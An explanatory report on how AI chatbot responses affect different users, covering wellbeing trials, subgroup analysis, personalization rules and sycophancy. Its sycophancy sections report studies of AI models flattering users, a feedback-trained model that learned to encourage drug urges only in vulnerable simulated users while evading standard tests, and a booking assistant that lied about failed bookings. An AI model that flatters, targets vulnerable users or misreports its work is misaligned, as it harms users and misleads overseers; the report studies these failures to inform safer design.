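Trials in 2025 and 2026 measured users' wellbeing directly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (p = 0.03), even though 84% of participants mostly used AI for productivity. A trial of this size can hardly show which users account for this average effect. If the effect was as large as estimated, a difference of that size between the effects in two halves of the participants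 would have reached significance only about 20% of the time.

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The pre-registered questions in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) are about the average effects of voice and topic, not the effects on particular kinds of user.

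The paper's first version reported that, after adjusting for time spent, people given voice chatbots were less lonely than people given text chatbots. But voice had increased the time people spent, so the adjusted comparison was no longer purely randomized. A revised version reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to use it, so loneliness and dependence could have led them to use it more.

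Fang and colleagues also looked for vulnerable users. People with a stronger tendency towards attachment were lonelier at the end of the trial, and people who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent. These traits predict who does badly, but not necessarily whom the chatbot harms. Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether people prone to attachment would have become just as lonely without one.

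Kirk and colleagues came closer to counting the people affected. Over the month, they tracked how much each participant liked the AI and how sad they felt when conversations ended. In 23% of participants, sadness grew while liking declined, which they treat as a sign of dependency. One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI. When the conversations were also emotional rather than political, one additional person showed it for every 11.

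One in 23 is a net increase of 4.3 percentage points. By Kallus's reasoning, the estimate implies that relationship-seeking AI produced the pattern in at least 4.3% of people, and in more if it prevented the pattern in others. However, the pattern describes what happened to people during the month, so it would not help a developer recognize a susceptible user on the first day.

Two other studies tested whether effects differ between users and found no significant differences. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some of 486 students access to a wellbeing app with an AI coach. Students with the app did better on several measures, including loneliness, and the effects did not vary significantly with demographics or initial mental health. Three of the six authors have ties to the app's company. The trial was also too small to detect modest differences.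 By the formulas above, it could reliably detect a difference in the app's effect between two halves of the students only if that difference was at least about half a standard deviation, which is larger than the app's whole effect on positive mood (0.33 by the final week).

In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) used causal forests to analyze survey data from US adults as if the frequency of AI use had been an experimental treatment. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on a depression questionnaire (95% interval −0.94 to 0.59), and a test for differences between users gave p = 0.81.

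Only 3,109 people took part in the follow-up. If 15% of them were frequent AI users, as in the first survey, a vulnerable group making up 2% of the sample would include about nine frequent users. Perlis and colleagues are right that they can't exclude harm to vulnerable people. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* similarly describes dependency on companion chatbots as documented in some subgroups but not yet measured as a causal effect in the population.

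### Intersecting groups and missing users

A response may affect people with a particular combination of characteristics in a way that no single characteristic reveals. Homan and colleagues analyzed safety ratings by 252 people from the United States and India. Neither ethnicity nor gender alone clearly predicted the ratings. But South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely.

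Groups quickly become small when an analyst combines characteristics. Eight ethnic categories, two genders, three age groups and two levels of education make 96 combinations, with fewer than three raters in each on average. Homan and colleagues crossed ethnicity with only one other characteristic at a time and used a multilevel model, which estimates results for small groups partly from the data on the others. Even so, their results for Indigenous raters come from only 10 people, however many conversations each of them judged.

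When users were grouped by ethnicity alone, the category "Other" showed the clearest difference. Its seven members included four people from Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds and two who preferred not to state their ethnicity. The researchers had merged them to protect their anonymity, so the result does not describe any actual community.

The people a response harms most may also be missing from the data. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them again about a year later. If 10% of those 439 had been harmed, the share among all 1,182 could be anywhere from about 4%, if none of the others were harmed, to about 67%, if all of them were. The study corrects statistically for dropout, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the people who didn't return.

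Studies include few or no members of other groups. Ali and colleagues had few participants who were conservatives, older adults or members of gender minorities. Kirk and colleagues studied only adults, as did Perlis and colleagues, although as many as 70% of American teenagers reportedly use AI companions.

### Wording a finding

Suppose an analyst searches half the data from the medicine example, suspects that detail harms users who are not fluent, and tests this on 330 such users in the other half. A careful report might read:

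> Among users who were not fluent in the language of the answer, 30% took their medicine correctly after the detailed answer and 70% after the short one, a difference of 40 percentage points (95% interval 30 to 50). We identified this group in one half of the data and tested it once in the other half.

If we take the two rates as exact, the detailed answer harmed between 40% and 70% of the users who are not fluent and may have helped up to 30% of them, so "detailed answers harm people who are not fluent" overstates the result. The result also doesn't establish that language is the reason, because the experiment randomized the answers but not the users' fluency. The difference between fluent and other users could come from education or from reading on a phone.

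Analysts who report safety ratings should say who made the judgment. Men in the study by Ali and colleagues rated the responses as less toxic, but that doesn't mean the responses did men less harm. Analysts who find no harmed group should state the smallest effect they could have detected. For a group that makes up 2% of a trial of 10,000, "we had an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 8 points" is more informative than "we found no harm".

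## Deciding when to personalize, and what can go wrong

A developer with sound estimates of who gains from a response and who loses must still decide which users get which answer. Differences between users matter here only if they change which answer is best. If detail raised an answer's value by 12 points for experts and 3 for novices, everyone should get the detailed answer, and personalizing would gain nothing.

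### What each rule is worth

In the running example, the effects on experts and novices cancel out, so detailed answers for everyone are worth as much as short answers for everyone. A developer who gives detailed answers only to experts raises the mean rating by $0.4\times12=4.8$ points. With perfect knowledge of each user's individual effect $\tau_i$, the gain would be

$$E[\max(\tau_i,0)]=0.4\times12.56+0.6\times1.20\approx5.7$$

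The group rule therefore achieves 84% of the possible gain, even though it gives 17% of users the style that suits them less. Those users mostly have weak preferences and lose 5.5 points on average.

The developer could also act on each user's own ratings, either as they are or shrunk towards the group mean. The table shows the average gain in points over using one style for everyone.

| Ratings of each kind of answer | Own ratings alone | Own ratings with shrinkage |
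|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 5.7 |

To collect eight ratings of each kind, the system has to show every user eight answers in the style that suits her group less, which loses about 77 points per user in total. The better estimate then gains 0.3 points per answer, so it takes about 240 later answers to make up the loss. Showing reliably that the individual rule beats the group rule at all would also take new ratings from about 12,000 users.

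Individual rules are worth more where people in the same group differ more. If individual effects within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, perfect knowledge of each person's effect would gain 8.9 points, while the group rule would still gain 4.8. But users also have to be consistent in their choices. Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalization as the gap between the accuracy of one model for everyone and the consistency of users' own choices.

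The simplest alternative is to ask users which style they want. If mistakes are equally common among users with strong and weak preferences, users have to name the right style 92% of the time for this to work as well as the group rule. Users who care a lot probably make fewer mistakes, so lower accuracy may be enough. In this example, it makes sense to use the group's style as the default and let users change it. This requires no rating history and helps the minority whom the group rule serves badly.

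### When feedback rewards the wrong thing

All of these gains are in ratings, and users can like answers that do them no good. The clearest example is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them without good reason.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its responses 0.46 points higher for quality than the other group rated theirs. They were also 1.03 points more convinced that they were right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. An analyst who used only the quality ratings would conclude that sycophancy helps.

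Adjusting for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly changed these results, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that anyone can be susceptible. But some people may still be much more susceptible than others. The trial could reliably detect a difference in the effect on willingness to repair between two halves of the participants only if that difference was at least about three quarters of a point, which is larger than the overall effect.

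Personalization can make matters worse when responses that raise a user's ratings also harm that user. Suppose flattery lowers the ratings of 90% of users by 5 points, and raises the ratings of the other 10% by 15 points but harms them. Flattery then lowers ratings by 3 points on average, so a developer who picks one style for everyone based on ratings won't flatter anybody. A developer who estimates the effects correctly and personalizes will flatter exactly the users it harms.

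A simulation showed that a language model can learn this by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges, such as to use drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

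Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the change. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when 75% of the data was safety data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes backfired. For example, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings instead learned to talk users out of booking. Since other language models played the users, the experiment shows what training on feedback can produce, but not how often.

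### Evidence since 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI reported that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users control more of ChatGPT's behavior.

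Real users' feedback shows the same tension. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type occurring in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues note that this could reflect a weakness of short-term feedback or a genuine wish to defer to the AI.

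Asking users what they prefer does not remove the tension. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In a separate three-week trial, people assigned to a sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people assigned to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others.

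Other results suggest that feedback rewards sycophancy less than these studies imply. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model. Under pressure from a user, the version instructed to be objective answered 82% of questions correctly, the unmodified version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. Users found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the unmodified one. The final quality of users' writing did not differ significantly between versions either, though with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed moderate differences.

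*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for a bias towards agreement in three preference datasets. In Community Alignment, the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative in 15.8% of comparisons and less agreeable in 14.3%. The gap was larger in the other two datasets, at 9 and 11 percentage points, but it often came from cases where the user was right.

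Giving models information about the user had a stronger effect. In a test of 14 models on messages that invited unwarranted agreement, adding a one-paragraph profile of the writer raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people, and all 14 models are now at least a generation old, so the figures do not show how often this happens in current products.

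For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 students and summarized them in memory profiles. Given these profiles, three of five models gave significantly more sycophantic personal advice, but GPT 5.1 did not. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that systems that extract and store memories are more sycophantic than models that read the earlier chats. Giving a model a general profile of the user could therefore make it more sycophantic, even if the developer only wants to personalize the length of its answers.

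### Losing the comparison after launch

Once a system follows the group rule, experts stop seeing short answers and novices stop seeing detailed ones. Overlap disappears, so new data can no longer show whether the rule is right. Suppose the system mistakes an expert for a novice. She gets only short answers and rates them 50 on average, as novices do. Nothing in her ratings shows that she would rate detailed answers 62. If she stops using the assistant, her ratings drop out of the data and the rule looks even better.

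*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in recommender systems, where users rate only the items they see, so the system amplifies its early guesses. Personalization also confounds later studies of other features, because it matches answers to users.

The developer can fix this by continuing to choose some answers at random and logging the probabilities. The table shows what this involves in the running example if the developer wants to measure the effect of detail on experts with a standard error of 2 points. It counts only the rating noise of 20 points.

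| Answers chosen at random | Average loss per answer, all users | Expert ratings needed | Total loss to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 points | 10,100 | 1,210 points |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 2,100 | 1,260 points |
| 20% | 1.0 points | 1,100 | 1,330 points |
| 100% | 4.8 points | 400 | 2,400 points |

The total loss is similar whether the developer randomizes 2% or 20% of answers. Randomizing a smaller share reduces the loss per answer but takes longer, so the best share depends mainly on how quickly users' tastes might change. A service with millions of users can randomize a very small share. Where a wrong answer could do real harm, the developer should randomize only the style and keep essentials, such as a warning about alcohol, in both versions.

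Athey and colleagues estimate that logging a second response that the user doesn't see doubles the cost of calling the language model. But the developer can generate these responses later and only for a sample of queries.

### Guessing who the user is

The group rule gains 4.8 points only if the developer knows who is an expert. If the system classifies users correctly with probability $q$ in both groups, the gain falls to $4.8\,(2q-1)$ points, which is only 2.9 points at 80% accuracy.

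A developer without data on expertise might use gender instead. Suppose half of users are women, and 30% of women and 50% of men are experts. The CATEs are then

$$\text{women: } 0.3\times12-0.7\times8=-2 \qquad\quad \text{men: } 0.5\times12-0.5\times8=+2$$

Both estimates are correct, and a developer who acts on them gives men detailed answers and women short ones. This gains an average of only 1 point per user, and the 30% of women who are experts lose an average of 12 points compared with getting detailed answers. Applying a correct group average to individuals in this way is stereotyping. Asking users one question about their expertise would gain nearly five times as much without using gender, assuming they answer accurately.

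Systems can also infer characteristics that users never meant to reveal. Jain and colleagues had two models guess participants' political views from two weeks of ordinary conversations. 71% of participants judged GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate, and 45% judged Claude Sonnet 4's so. When a model inferred the views correctly, its explanations of political topics also reflected them more closely. Personalization could reinforce existing opinions in this way without anyone asking for it. In the study by Naveed and Fain, however, the more agreeable versions did not significantly change how often people revised their opinions.

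Individual estimates require a history for each user, which the developer must store and protect. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is unclear how users could enforce a right to be forgotten once a large model has learned from their data. A developer can reduce this problem by storing each user's tastes as a few separate numbers, which are easy to show to the user and to delete.

### Bounds on personalization

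Kirk and colleagues also make a case for personalization. Fewer than 100 paid annotators typically supply the feedback for standard training, so a supposedly neutral model is already tailored to their tastes and to the developers' instructions. OpenAI's WebGPT, for example, favored Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like. Personalization could serve people who write in a dialect, have a disability or hold minority values, and it could give users more control.

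They propose allowing this within three tiers of rules:

1. Some outputs, such as incitement to terrorism, are illegal or nearly always so, and the company that provides the model must block them for everyone.
2. Companies that provide models or applications can add their own restrictions, such as banning extremist views, and requirements, such as presenting several viewpoints on contested topics.
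3. Users decide everything else, including tone and length.

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes tiered limits on personalization, in which no tier can override the one above it. It bases the top tier on national law and international human rights, and expects companies to set different limits within those bounds.

One objection to these bounds is that they return power to the few companies that personalization was supposed to take it from. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a widely used model's restrictions carry over to every application built on it. Competition between companies with different limits reduces the problem, but only if users have several good models to choose from. The 2023 paper also leaves open which principles should decide what belongs in each tier.

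A second objection concerns autonomy. If an adult wants a flattering assistant and harms nobody else, John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which Kirk and colleagues cite, seems to permit it. One reply is that selecting a flattering tone is a choice, while teaching the system to flatter through a passing thumbs up is not. Kirk and colleagues likewise do not assume that personalization, especially from implicit signals, leads to outcomes users would endorse on reflection.

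Bounds on content also miss harms that depend on who receives a response. "You were right to be angry" breaks no law or policy, and may comfort one user while encouraging another to end a friendship. To reduce such harms, a company could let length, jargon and examples vary between users, but not factual claims, warnings or the willingness to contradict a user. This would not prevent every harm, since a response can flatter through tone alone, but it would rule out much of what Williams and colleagues observed.

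Finally, anyone with enough skill and computing power can adapt a model with downloadable weights and ignore the bounds. Kirk and colleagues concede that enforcement will always be imperfect. Bounds on the most popular services would still protect most users.

### Before acting on an estimate

A developer who has estimated that detail helps experts and not novices could check the following before changing what users see:

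- **The best answer differs between the groups.** The confidence intervals for the two effects should lie on opposite sides of zero. If they do not, one style for everyone may be just as good.
- **The rule pays off for new users.** The gain from giving detailed answers only to experts is the average of $\pi(X_i)\,\hat\varphi_i$ over held-out users, where $\pi$ is 1 for experts and 0 for novices, and $\hat\varphi_i$ is the DR-learner's pseudo-outcome. With 400 users in the running example, it has a standard error of about 1.4 points.
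- **An outcome other than approval agrees.** For medical answers, this could be whether users can state the correct dose a day later. If detail raises experts' ratings but lowers their accuracy, the developer should not act on the ratings.
- **The rule uses the relevant characteristic.** A rule based on gender or language as a stand-in for expertise should give way to a question about expertise.
- **Nothing else changes with the style.** The developer should test the personalized system for factual errors, missing warnings and unwarranted agreement, separately for each group and with real user profiles in place.
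- **Users can see and reverse the choice.** If a rule would embarrass the company once users learned of it, the company should not use it.
- **The comparison continues.** A small random share of answers, logged probabilities and a date for repeating the analysis allow the developer to notice when the rule stops working.
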